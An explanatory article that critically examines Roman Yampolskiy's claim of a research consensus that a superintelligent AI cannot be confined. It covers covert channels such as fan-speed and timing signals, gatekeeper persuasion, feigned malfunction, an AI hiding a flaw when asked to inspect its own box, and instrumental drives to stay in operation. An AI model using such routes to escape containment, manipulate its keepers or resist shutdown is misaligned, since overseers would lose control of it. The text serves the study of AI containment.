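# Is there a consensus that a superintelligent AI cannot be boxed? Roman Yampolskiy's claim and the evidence for it

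## What AI boxing is and what it is meant to prevent

AI boxing means running an artificial intelligence in an environment that restricts what it can affect and whom it can reach. It is also called containment or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the three words interchangeably. It uses containment to mean barriers that stop an AI from falsifying its own tests, taking over more computing resources, hiding copies of itself in a device's firmware or breaking into machines on the internet. Such barriers let people study or use a system that they do not yet trust.

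Much of the writing on boxing concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed the best human minds in virtually every domain. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who co-wrote the guidelines, has written since 2012 that researchers broadly agree such an AI cannot be kept confined. What such an agreement would mean depends on what counts as a box and what counts as an escape.

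### A box with one terminal

A laboratory has trained an AI whose behaviour its staff cannot yet predict. They install it on a single computer in a locked room, with no network cable or wireless card. One employee types questions at a text terminal and reads the answers on the screen. She can also release the AI, which makes her what the literature calls a gatekeeper. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls a confined AI like this one, which can only answer questions, an oracle AI.

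The laboratory has authorised only questions going in and text coming out, for this one reader. A leak is any other flow of information across the boundary. Suppose the AI changes the speed of the cooling fan by varying the processor's workload, and a telephone in the next room records the changes in pitch. This is a leak even if the program stays on its computer and nobody ever decodes the recording.

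Information can also leak into the box. The employee might give the AI a folder of documents to summarise without noticing that one describes the alarms meant to catch the AI misbehaving. Babcock and colleagues treat this kind of information as sensitive, because an AI that knows where the alarms are can work around them.

An AI escapes when it gains influence or exchanges information outside the box in a way its keepers did not authorise. The most obvious example is a copy of the program running on a computer with internet access. The AI could also give an employee helpful code that does something she did not intend when she runs it on her office computer. Or it could persuade her to plug in a network cable against the laboratory's rules. A search for hidden signals would not detect this persuasion, because the whole conversation would pass through the approved terminal.

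Disconnecting the computer from the internet (an "air gap") is only part of a box. Babcock and colleagues expect that laboratories testing an advanced AI will be able to do this. But they point out that an air gap doesn't protect the tests, the monitoring software or the hardware, because these are on the same side of the gap as the AI. An AI that secretly altered its test results could be released with the laboratory's approval. They therefore want security boundaries inside the box as well as around it.

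### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea of confining a program is older than the worry about superintelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to run a program so that it "cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller". His concern was commercial privacy. A customer runs a service, meaning a program that somebody else wrote and owns, on his own confidential data. If the service does its job badly, the customer can complain and show the wrong answers as evidence. If it passes his data to its owner, there will usually be no sign of it.

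Lampson listed ways a service could do this. It could write the data to a file that its owner reads later, or send the owner a message. It could hide information in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. It could exploit the locks that prevent two programs from opening the same file in conflicting ways. An open file can stand for a one and a closed file for a zero, so with three files, one for the data and two to keep time, the service can send a stream of bits to another program. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and a program running at the same time could observe the slowdown.

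He sorted these routes into three categories:

- Storage channels are places that the service can write to and an outside program can read, such as files. The file locks belong here too.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill, and that can carry extra information.
- Covert channels are, in Lampson's words, "not intended for information transfer at all". His example is the effect of the service on the load of the system.

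Yampolskiy has applied Lampson's terms to AI. *The AI containment problem*, his version for a general audience, gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel and a cooling fan that sends Morse code as an example of a covert one. It does not name Lampson's third type, the storage channel, which in the laboratory example would be a hard disk that the staff later move to another machine.

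The terminal itself can serve as a covert channel. In *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of university lecture slides, Shmatikov describes timing channels, which carry information through the timing of events rather than their content. If the AI can choose to answer after either two or four seconds, each answer carries one bit beyond its text. The employee may not notice, but someone with access to the terminal's log could read the message.

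Covert channels are hard to close because a very faint signal is enough. Lampson observed that a suitable code will get information through reliably however small the program's effect on the system, provided that the effect is not zero. A calculation shows the scale. Suppose that someone listening to the fan tries to tell "fast" from "slow" and is wrong with probability *p*. The standard result for such a channel is that each signal can carry

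1 − H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

If the listener does no better than a coin toss, *p* is one half and the channel carries no information. If he is right 51 times in 100, each signal carries about 0.0003 bits, so the AI needs roughly 3,500 signals to send one reliable bit. At one signal a second, it can send about 25 bits a day. That is far too little to transmit a copy of the AI, but enough to pick out one of about 30 million messages that both sides know in advance.

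The simplest remedy Lampson proposed is total isolation, under which a confined program cannot call any other program. He called this "quite impractical", because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. A weaker rule lets a confined program call others if each of them is either trusted or also confined. For the remaining channels, he suggested masking. The customer, not the service, decides what goes into the bill and how much load the program puts on the machine. The operating system enforces these decisions, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. The laboratory could similarly release every answer exactly one minute after the question and run the fan at a constant speed.

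Enforcement of this kind can take a lot of resources. A customer who will accept some leakage can instead limit how much information the covert channels carry. Lampson thought that a rigorous method for finding all the channels was unlikely for any system of even moderate complexity, although he argued that a trustworthy operating system was possible.

Lampson's problem changes in two ways when the confined program is an AI. Lampson treated the caller as the one safe recipient, because the data already belonged to the caller. In the laboratory, the caller is the employee at the terminal, and the text she is supposed to read might itself do harm. Lampson's service also had an accomplice, an owner who had written the code and knew where to look for the message. An AI with no accomplice outside would have to find a recipient, persuade someone to become one, or send something that works without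 anyone's cooperation, such as malicious code.

### Yampolskiy's definition

Yampolskiy brought the two subjects together in *Leakproofing the singularity*, a paper with a 2011 copyright date that appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked whether a singularity could be "leakproof", meaning that people could keep a runaway growth in machine intelligence sealed off from the world while it took place. Yampolskiy (2011) set out to formalise that question as the AI confinement problem. He defined it as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the authority in charge has approved the exchange.

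The definition covers any unauthorised exchange of information, whether or not it causes damage. If the AI in the locked room uses the fan to trade a few harmless words with a stranger, confinement has failed, even though the program has not moved and nobody has been harmed. The definition also lets the keepers approve any traffic they like, so a laboratory that authorises long conversations with the AI has not breached confinement, however unwise the conversations may be.

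### Limiting what an AI can do, and shaping what it aims at

Boxing is one of several proposals for keeping a very capable AI from doing harm. The usual classification of these proposals comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces it as a table. Bostrom divides the methods into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which tries to give it acceptable goals from the start.

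He lists boxing as one of four capability control methods. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating, for instance through rewards that humans administer. Stunting means running the AI on slow hardware or giving it poor data. Tripwires are tests and alarms that shut the AI down if it crosses a set limit; *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, also mentions "honey pots", temptations that would expose an AI with bad aims if it took them. These methods overlap. The laboratory would probably want tripwires inside its box, and an AI cut off from the internet is to some degree stunted.

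Boxing can be physical or informational. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes physical boxing as control over the devices through which the AI acts. This could mean giving it no robotic arms and perhaps keeping it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, since a computer can emit them just by moving electrons around its circuits. Informational boxing restricts what the AI can learn and express. In the extreme case, the AI may answer only "yes" or "no" on a terminal. The laboratory uses both kinds, with the locked room as the physical box and the text terminal as the informational one.

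Motivation selection covers attempts to program ethical principles directly, to train the AI to stay within modest bounds, to give it a procedure for working out better moral rules than its makers could write down, or to enhance a mind that is already benign. Most researchers now call this alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what its makers or humanity intend. A box is for cases where alignment has failed or nobody can yet tell whether it has succeeded, since an aligned AI would not need one.

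### Why an AI might act to get out

Boxing matters mainly if a boxed AI would have a reason to leave. The argument that it would is based on how leaving could help it achieve its goals, not on resentment or a love of freedom. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the idea instrumental convergence: some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include keeping its present goals, acquiring resources, and staying in operation, since an agent that no longer exists cannot finish its task. Suppose a boxed AI's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. Its keepers can switch it off or change its goal, and they allow it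 only one computer. It would calculate more digits outside the box, where it could avoid their interference and use more computers.

Bostrom qualified the thesis. The instrumental reasons hold for a wide range of goals and situations, but not all, and knowing that an agent has such reasons does not tell anyone which actions it will take. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and compared acting on instrumental reasons to filing a tax return, which people do for the sake of other things. Box designers can use the thesis as a cautious assumption. Babcock and colleagues remark that even if it is false, it gives a sort of upper bound on how difficult the problem could be.

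### Which AI is in the box

People arguing about boxing often switch between systems of very different ability. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy distinguished between controlling narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, and gave these sub-types as one reason the problem is hard to define.

Current AI agents are programs built around a language model that can run commands, write code and use other software on a person's behalf. Developers commonly run them in a sandbox, an isolated software environment with limited access to files and networks. Anyone with an agent and a sandbox can test whether the sandbox contains the agent.

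Human-level general AI, or AGI, is a system that performs about as well as a person at most cognitive tasks. The definition requires breadth. Babcock and colleagues mention the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of superhuman skill that did not carry over to anything else. Their earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), starts from the premise that a prudent team would test such a system thoroughly before using it, but that testing is itself risky once the system is as intelligent as its testers. A laboratory containing an AI of this kind can at least draw on experience with skilled human attackers and persuasive human prisoners.

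No one has such experience with a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Bostrom's description of it as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and those fields would include computer security and persuasion. Claims about whether a box could hold it rest on reasoning from general principles or on extrapolation from weaker systems.

An AI may also become more capable while it is boxed. Babcock and colleagues describe two views of how AI might develop. In a soft takeoff, capabilities rise gradually and the staff have time to learn by experiment what the system can do. In a hard takeoff, capabilities rise very rapidly after some critical point, perhaps because the AI has become good enough at AI research to improve itself. A laboratory that built its box for a human-level system could then be relying on the same locked room and terminal to hold a superintelligence.

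## What Yampolskiy claimed, and where the claim comes from

Yampolskiy's claim about agreement among researchers is a single sentence that he published at least four times between 2012 and 2022, with small changes. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argued that people cannot fully control an advanced AI. In a short subsection on "Uncontainability", he wrote that the general consensus among researchers about ways of restricting an AI "seems to be" that "confinement is impossible to successfully maintain".

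### The sentence and its reference

Yampolskiy put the sentence in quotation marks and cited his own 2012 paper, *Leakproofing the singularity*, by reference number. Elsewhere in the 2020 paper he introduces quotations from his earlier work with "Yampolskiy writes", but here only the reference list shows that he is quoting himself. A reader who does not check it could easily take the sentence for someone else's finding.

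The word "seems" shows that Yampolskiy was giving his impression of the literature, and he offered no survey or count of papers to support it. The rest of the quotation gives a single example, Chalmers, who had written that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless".

Yampolskiy then quoted Pittman and colleagues, who thought that one way of isolating an AI "may lead to AGI leakage across the containment barrier". He also cited the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that containment is incomputable, but noted that it holds "only for arbitrary programs".

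His own summary is stronger than any of this. He wrote that boxing had been found "unlikely to be successful", and concluded in the same sentence that "powerful AI systems are uncontainable". The works he cited there include *The AGI Containment Problem*, a paper he co-wrote that led to the 2017 guidelines for building containers.

The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2022. It repeats the sentence word for word and still cites the 2012 paper as the source. Yampolskiy remarks in the introduction that AI safety had by then become a field with hundreds of papers and books a year, but he relied on a sentence he had written ten years earlier for what people in that field thought about boxing.

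### The evidence he gave in 2012

Yampolskiy gave more of the evidence in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), a book chapter that reviews proposals for dealing with superintelligent machines. The chapter contains nearly the same sentence, but there the consensus is about "such an approach", meaning keeping a superintelligent agent in sealed hardware. The version he later quoted has "AI restriction methods" instead, which could cover much more.

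The chapter names five people in its discussion of confinement:

- Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued against it. He imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does, and who eventually offers them "helpful advice" that happens to set him free.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, played the part of a boxed AI in five games against human gatekeepers. Using only text chat, he persuaded three of them to release him. Yampolskiy credits him with doing the most to discredit boxing.
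- Chalmers argued that any useful information from the AI would affect the people outside. He nevertheless recommended keeping the first AI systems in simulated worlds until people understood how they behaved. He thought this safer than giving them bodies, even if it was not foolproof.
- Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed confining such machines so that people could study their outputs and use them safely.
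- Bostrom proposed the oracle AI.

The chapter is a fair summary of an early debate, but the five people it names did not agree with one another. Two argued against boxing, two proposed forms of it, and Chalmers did some of both. Vinge offered a thought experiment and Yudkowsky a handful of games between humans, neither of which is evidence of what other researchers believed.

Yampolskiy could have named more people who agreed with him. Elsewhere in the 2020 paper he quotes András Kornai, who wrote that "no physical interlock or other safety mechanism can be devised to restrain AGIs", and Telmo Menezes, who called superhuman intelligences "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints" created by human designers. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter were more cautious. They thought that controlling a far more intelligent system that was trying to escape "may be nearly impossible",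 but that its designers had the advantage of choosing its goals.

So others shared Yampolskiy's opinion, but a collection of quotations cannot show how common it was. Menezes's version also makes escape part of the definition of superhuman intelligence, which leaves nothing to investigate. Yampolskiy complained of an "absence of proofs or rigor" among those who think AI uncontrollable, and he found the optimists' arguments no more convincing.

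### How the wording changed between 2012 and 2026

Yampolskiy cites *Leakproofing the singularity* for the impossibility of confinement, but that paper, also by Yampolskiy, proposes a way to improve confinement. Its abstract offers a protocol for a more secure environment that "might delay potential negative effect from the technological singularity" while humanity benefits from the superintelligence. These positions are compatible, because someone can believe that all confinement will eventually fail and still try to improve it. But someone who reads only the consensus sentence would not guess that Yampolskiy had proposed a confinement protocol.

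Yampolskiy continued this work with Babcock and others. In their 2017 guidelines, they aimed to help researchers develop reliable sandboxing software for "intelligent programs of all levels". They said the software would maintain a "certain level of safety" against information leaks, manipulation of the staff and cyberattacks from inside the container, but they did not promise complete safety.

Early in the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy also made a milder claim of consensus. He wrote that people generally agree that capability control methods, which include boxing, are "at best temporary safety measures" and not a long-term solution. He cited only Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so this claim also rests on a single source, though one by another author. The two claims are compatible if "successfully maintain" means "maintain for ever". If it means "maintain for any length of time", they conflict,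 because a temporary measure has to work for a while.

In *The AI containment problem*, which was online by June 2022, Yampolskiy wrote that it was "unlikely that long-term and secure confinement of AI is possible". He hoped that his protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. That October, he described AI as "uncontainable in the long-term". On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he said that AI will always escape. In a 2026 interview, he again described boxing as a way to gain time.

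Strong and mild versions of the claim both appear in 2012, 2020 and 2022, with no steady trend toward either. Nearly all of them are consistent with the view that every box will eventually fail but that the delay still has some value.

Yampolskiy's standard of success in the 2020 paper helps explain why he can recommend boxes and also call them failures. Where human extinction is possible, he wrote, there is "no such thing as partial safety". By that standard, a box that holds for twenty years and then fails has not solved the problem, however useful those years were.

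Second, he deliberately considered the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and left easier cases for future work. He pointed out that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable. His conclusion about containment therefore applies to the hardest system anyone might have to contain, and does not establish whether a laboratory's sandbox will contain the agent it is currently testing.

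### Using the claim as a premise: escape from a simulated universe

In *Hacking the Simulation*, Yampolskiy (2022) started from the premise that long-term containment is impossible and drew a conclusion about whether we could escape our universe if the simulation hypothesis is true, without asking whether it is. This hypothesis is the idea that our world is a computer program run by beings outside it.

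His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. No box can hold a superintelligent AI in the long term.
2. If our universe is a simulation, it is also a box. Any AI that we build is inside it, and a box that we put around the AI is only an inner layer.
3. A superintelligent AI built here would therefore eventually get out of the simulation.
4. If it can get itself out, it can help us out too.

Conversely, if we could never escape, even with a superintelligence's help, then at least one box can hold a superintelligence, and containment is possible in theory. Yampolskiy presents either result as good news, for people who hope to escape if boxes fail or for AI safety researchers if they hold. He concludes that "one or the other must be true".

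He then adds a caveat that undermines this conclusion. Perhaps a higher intelligence can box a lower one, but not the other way round. If the simulators are more intelligent than any AI we could build, and the AI is more intelligent than us, both of his alternatives would be false. We could not hold the AI, and neither we nor the AI could leave the simulation.

Both could also be true, since we might live in a poorly secured simulation and still be able to build a secure box for an AI. Yampolskiy suggests that a simulation built as a prison would probably have strong security, while one built for entertainment would have little.

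The fourth step also has a gap, since an AI able to help us escape might not want to. Yampolskiy notes that an AI that rapidly improved itself might become more intelligent than the simulators, unless they had planned for that.

The caveat also changes the first step from "no box can hold a superintelligence" to "no box can hold a superintelligence if its builders are less intelligent than the prisoner". This second version matters to human laboratories, and it makes the outcome depend on the gap in intelligence between the AI and its builders. It gives no reason to expect that a box will fail against an AI about as capable as its builders.

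The support for the first step is thin. In the abstract, Yampolskiy attributes it to "the state-of-the-art literature on AI containment", but in the argument itself he gives two references. He cites a 2017 chapter he wrote with Stuart Armstrong for the statement that boxing is not a sustainable long-term solution, and a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues for the statement that AI "will eventually escape". He had described that proof, in a journal article a few months earlier, as holding only for arbitrary programs.

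*Seeds of Science*, a journal that specialises in speculative work, published the paper in March 2023 as *How to Escape From the Simulation*. A post of the same name drew attention to it on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, and one reader objected to the premise, writing, "I don't think that's established in any general sense". The reader argued that the simulations people expect to use for holding an AI are very permeable, because their keepers want to get something useful out of them, and that nobody had considered a container with no input from the outside world.

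The last point is mistaken. Chalmers had considered a completely sealed system, and Yampolskiy reported in 2012 that Chalmers thought it pointless because nobody could interact with it or even observe it. But the rest of the objection is good. Much of the case against boxes concerns boxes with a terminal and a person reading it. Yampolskiy concedes that humans in a simulation would have no device for talking to the simulators, would know nothing of their social life and probably would not know their language. The AI in the locked room could try to persuade the employee. If we were in a simulation, we could try that only if the simulators chose to communicate, so the failure of boxes that allow conversation is weak evidence that a box without it would fail.

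David Wood introduced Yampolskiy's argument to magazine readers in a 2023 Mindplex article, *Surprising new insights on AI superintelligence from the simulation hypothesis*, and repeated the claim that the "consensus opinion" was that long-term containment is impossible. The article is not independent evidence of what researchers think, because Wood was writing about Yampolskiy's paper, in which Yampolskiy had thanked him for helpful discussions.

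### Three claims about boxes

People can mean at least three things when they say that nobody can box a superintelligence:

- **The zero-leak claim:** no box that is useful to its keepers can be free of every leak.
- **The permanence claim:** no box can hold a superintelligence for ever.
- **The no-useful-time claim:** no box can hold a dangerous AI long enough for the delay to matter.

The zero-leak claim does not imply either of the others. The cooling fan that leaks 25 bits a day breaches confinement, but at that rate a copy of the AI could not get out. Whether a leak leads to an escape depends on how much information gets through and what somebody outside could do with it.

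The permanence claim is easy to confuse with the no-useful-time claim, but the first can be true of a box when the second is false. Suppose a box has a 1% chance of failing each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The probability that it holds for *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten years, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand. The box will almost certainly fail eventually, so the permanence claim is true of it, but a laboratory that needs ten years still has about a 90% chance of getting them.

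An imperfect box will not necessarily fail eventually. If its keepers could halve the risk of failure every year, starting from 1%, the chance that it would ever fail would be only about 2%. The claim that no box can hold a superintelligence permanently therefore also assumes that the risk does not shrink this quickly. That assumption is reasonable, because a superintelligence may get better at escaping faster than its keepers get better at building boxes, but it still needs an argument.

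In the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy quotes a more general principle from his earlier work, which he called the Fundamental Thesis of Security. It holds that "every security system will eventually fail", and he added, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." No observation could count against this thesis, because a box that had held for a century could still fail later. The thesis also covers every security system and gives no date for failure, so it doesn't help in deciding how long a particular box will last.

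The no-useful-time claim is the strongest of the three. It implies the permanence claim, since a box that can't hold a superintelligence for a useful period can't hold it forever, but the permanence claim doesn't imply it. Yampolskiy doesn't make the no-useful-time claim in any of the statements above, and his hope for "a little more time" suggests that he rejects it.

The most natural reading of Yampolskiy's sentence about a consensus is the permanence claim, because the sentence concerns whether confinement can be maintained. But the example that follows it, Chalmers's remark about a leakproof system, supports the zero-leak claim. A researcher could agree with Chalmers that some information will always get out without having an opinion on whether the AI will escape.

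### Two meanings of "impossible"

The word "impossible" is also ambiguous. In the introduction to the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy quotes a distinction that Yudkowsky drew in a 2008 essay, *On Doing the Impossible*. The word can mean that there is a mathematical proof, from stated axioms, that nobody can do a thing, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky added that he had always used it in the second sense.

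The difference matters because a proof holds as long as its axioms fit the case, while a statement that nobody can see a way to box a superintelligence could become false as soon as somebody finds one. Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample refutes it. Yudkowsky was defending the attempt to build a benevolent AI, but the warning applies equally to boxing.

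Yampolskiy wrote that he was aiming for the first sense, and the 2020 paper contains proofs. In one, a person gives an AI the order "Disobey!" Whether the AI follows the order or not, it has disobeyed. He concludes that no AI can be under perfect explicit control, by which he means carrying out every command literally.

Even if this argument is sound, it is about obedience. A box is meant to work on an AI that ignores every order, so the paradox has no bearing on whether a box will hold. The incomputability theorem is more relevant, and it is a proof in the first sense, but it concerns arbitrary programs. The consensus sentence comes with no axioms or proof, so it can only be a report that researchers see no way to keep a superintelligence confined.

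One of Yampolskiy's quotations shows how easily the two senses are confused. His list of statements that AI is uncontrollable includes a passage from another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, *Shut up and do the impossible!* In it, Yudkowsky says that proposals such as keeping an AI in a box will not work, "because Friendly AI is impossible". A few pages earlier, Yampolskiy quotes the same essay among statements by people who think control is possible. In that passage, Yudkowsky says of building a friendly AI, "It's not truly impossible, I can see that much."

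## The case that a superintelligence would always get out

Yampolskiy gave no argument for his sentence about a consensus, but his other writings and those of Chalmers contain the parts of one. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. A box is useful only if something comes out of it.
2. Whatever comes out can influence people or carry hidden information.
3. The keepers must close every hole, while the AI needs to find only one.
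4. A superintelligence can find holes that its keepers cannot conceive of.
5. It has unlimited time to look for them.

If all this is true, it seems that a superintelligence that tries to leave its box will eventually succeed. This argument depends on the AI's skill at escaping, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues argue from the limits of computation.

### Chalmers on the leakproof world

Chalmers supplied the argument that a useful box must let something out, although he at first advocated boxing. A 2009 blog post about a talk he gave, *the leakproof singularity*, lists his four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", give it no external input, and go slow. In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets people leave a simulated world. Chalmers told his audience that this approach was both the safest and the most plausible route to superintelligence.

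He was more sceptical when he published the idea in 2010. He used "leakproof" to describe a simulated world that nothing can leave, including information. But people would build such a world to learn from it, so they would at least have to watch it. As soon as they did, information would leave the simulation and affect what they did next. This is why he called a leakproof system impossible or, if nobody can observe it, pointless.

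Information leaking into the box also matters. The keepers will probably have some way to release the AI, and an AI that understands people can try to get them to use it, even without talking to them. For example, if an AI in a simulated world had read many human novels and suspected it was being watched, it could nurse its simulated neighbours through a plague to impress the watchers with its kindness. Chalmers concluded that the keepers would have to withhold information about humanity, and even remove design quirks that might reveal that the world had designers. He expected a superintelligence to find some clues anyway, or to plan its escape in case designers existed.

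He still recommended virtual worlds for early systems, at human level or somewhat above it, because he expected that people could observe them safely for at least an initial period. He relaxed his rule against external input to a rule that it should be minimised.

Chalmers supports Yampolskiy's claim, but not in the passage that Yampolskiy quotes. That passage, about a leakproof system, counts mere observation as a leak. Yampolskiy's own definition exempts any exchange that the keepers approve, so under it a laboratory that watches its simulation has suffered no breach. The passage therefore supports even the zero-leak claim only if the approved channel also carries something the keepers did not approve.

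A page later, however, Chalmers wrote that a superintelligence that wanted to leave its virtual world would almost certainly manage to. That is close to the permanence claim, and Yampolskiy could have quoted it instead. But it is one philosopher's judgement, and Chalmers also advised boxing every AI that precedes superintelligence. When he later replied to Yampolskiy's paper on leakproofing, he praised it but doubted that people should keep an AI boxed for ever if they had reason to believe it was benign. He thought somebody would probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

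### What an answer can do

Even plain text can help an AI to escape. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists several ways out of a box, among them persuading or tricking the gatekeepers and pretending to malfunction so that they disable the containment for a while. The employee at the terminal might see garbled answers and carry the computer to a repair workshop that has a network. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that people could simply become dependent on the AI. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, quote a maxim of the security expert Bruce Schneier: "Only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people." (The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.)

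The keepers can respond by limiting how much the AI can say. If it may answer only "yes" or "no", twenty answers carry at most twenty bits, too few for a persuasive letter or a malicious program. This supports the oracle paper's claim that an AI restricted to answering questions is "strictly safer" than one that can act freely.

But even a one-bit answer can matter a great deal if the question is "Is this code safe to run?" Narrow channels also make the AI less useful, which gives its keepers a reason to widen them. Chalmers pointed out that an AI could describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save if it had access to the world. These claims might be true, so a keeper might agree to release it without having been tricked. How often people give in to such appeals is an empirical question, but any channel wide enough to deliver most of the benefits of a superintelligence also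 gives it some influence over its keepers.

### One hole against many

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy says that defenders must protect an infinite surface, whereas "attackers only need to find one exploit". Software security professionals have long worried about this asymmetry. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, acknowledges in *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) that attackers have had the advantage for this reason. Software companies had quietly given up on removing every exploitable flaw and tried to make attacks too expensive for most attackers.

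Mozilla now thinks defenders can win. It used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, to search Firefox for security flaws, and fixed 271 in a single release. An earlier Anthropic model had led to fixes for 22. Previously, an attacker could spend months of expert labour finding one flaw that automated tools had missed. If an AI model can find such flaws without that labour, defenders can find them first. Mozilla expects to be able to find them all because, it wrote, "the defects are finite".

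Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. But attackers can use it too. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the UK AI Security Institute confirmed that the same model can carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself.

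A box should be easier to defend than a browser. Firefox contains decades of old code that its developers can't stop to rewrite, whereas a laboratory can write a small box from scratch and has only one machine to repair. The laboratory can also add layers, so that the AI would need more than one flaw to escape. Firefox runs each website in a separate sandbox, and attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that displays the page with another in the sandbox. If a box has four layers and the AI has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each, its chance of getting through all four is one in 10,000, assuming the layers fail independently. But if one employee has the keys to all four, persuading her could be enough.

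The comparison with Firefox also fails in a way that favours the AI. Mozilla had an excellent flaw-finder on its side, but the people containing a superintelligence might have nothing as good except the superintelligence itself. If they asked it to inspect the box, it could leave out the flaw it meant to use. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on which side is better at finding flaws, and that would probably be the superintelligence.

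### Holes that nobody has thought of

Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that squirrels plotting to kill humans would think of some methods, but never the ones humans could devise. He was talking about how a superintelligence might kill people, but the same reasoning applies to how it might escape, because its keepers can guard only against methods they can imagine.

Yampolskiy has tried to prove a version of this, that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents this as an impossibility result, and his 2020 paper on controllability includes a short proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, the proof goes, that person could make the same decisions and so would be equally intelligent. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

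Yampolskiy's unpredictability result proves at most that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's actions. A beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, but can be sure that a grandmaster with only a king left will not deliver checkmate. A box is meant to put the AI in a similar position, where no sequence of actions available to it leads to escape. Yampolskiy notes that his result does not rule out better-than-chance statistical predictions.

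Chess, however, has complete rules that everyone knows, while the keepers of a box have only partial knowledge of their hardware, their staff and perhaps physics. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes physical laws among the means an AI might use to send messages or escape. The keepers also can't easily test their safeguards in advance. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker point out that a person can play a human-level AI in such a test, but nobody can play a system beyond human ability.

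Mozilla has some evidence to the contrary. It had seen no flaw in Firefox that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it doubts that future models will discover entirely new kinds, because people designed Firefox in modules that other people can reason about. It adds that this could change if AI writes more of the code and makes it too complex for humans to understand, which is a good reason to keep a box simple. But this evidence comes from one program and the models available in early 2026, so it is a weak guide to what a superintelligence would find.

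It is therefore plausible that a superintelligence would find flaws in its box that its keepers had missed. But it could only exploit flaws that exist, and its skill at finding them does not establish that every box has one.

### Unlimited time

A boxed AI has unlimited time only if its keepers allow it. They can switch it off after a week, and Chalmers observed that they could also slow the clock of a simulated world while they worked on something else.

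They can also limit how often they use the AI, since a laboratory with a finite list of problems does not need a box that lasts for ever. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) considers an oracle with a one-in-10,000 chance of making a tragic error each time someone uses it. If people ask it 1,000 questions and then stop, the chance that it makes no such error is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

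One reply is that a superintelligence might think much faster than people do. If it thought a million times faster, like Vinge's prisoner, it could do over 2,700 years of thinking in a day. But it would still have only one day of conversations with the employee, and if it needed to learn how she reacts, it would have to wait for her. Speed helps most with plans it can work out entirely from what it already knows.

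Another reply is that people will not stop using the AI. The owner of a valuable oracle will always have another question, and a laboratory that switches off its AI may have competitors that leave theirs running. This seems likely, but it is a prediction about human behavior, and a law or a laboratory's decision could make it false.

### From "can fail" to "will fail"

The argument so far shows that a box can fail. Yampolskiy concludes that it will fail because he holds that every security system eventually fails. He and "Spellchecker" called this claim a theorem in 2016. He repeated it in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), and by 2020 he was calling it a thesis.

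The later name is more accurate, because the 2016 paper contains no proof. It quotes Schneier and the novelist Salman Rushdie on the limits of security, and lists many safeguards that people have defeated, including locks, bank vaults, passwords and maximum-security prisons. According to Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, every safeguard in history has eventually failed. But the list shows only that some safeguards of each kind have failed. Many vaults were never broken into, and a list made up only of failures can't show how often safeguards fail.

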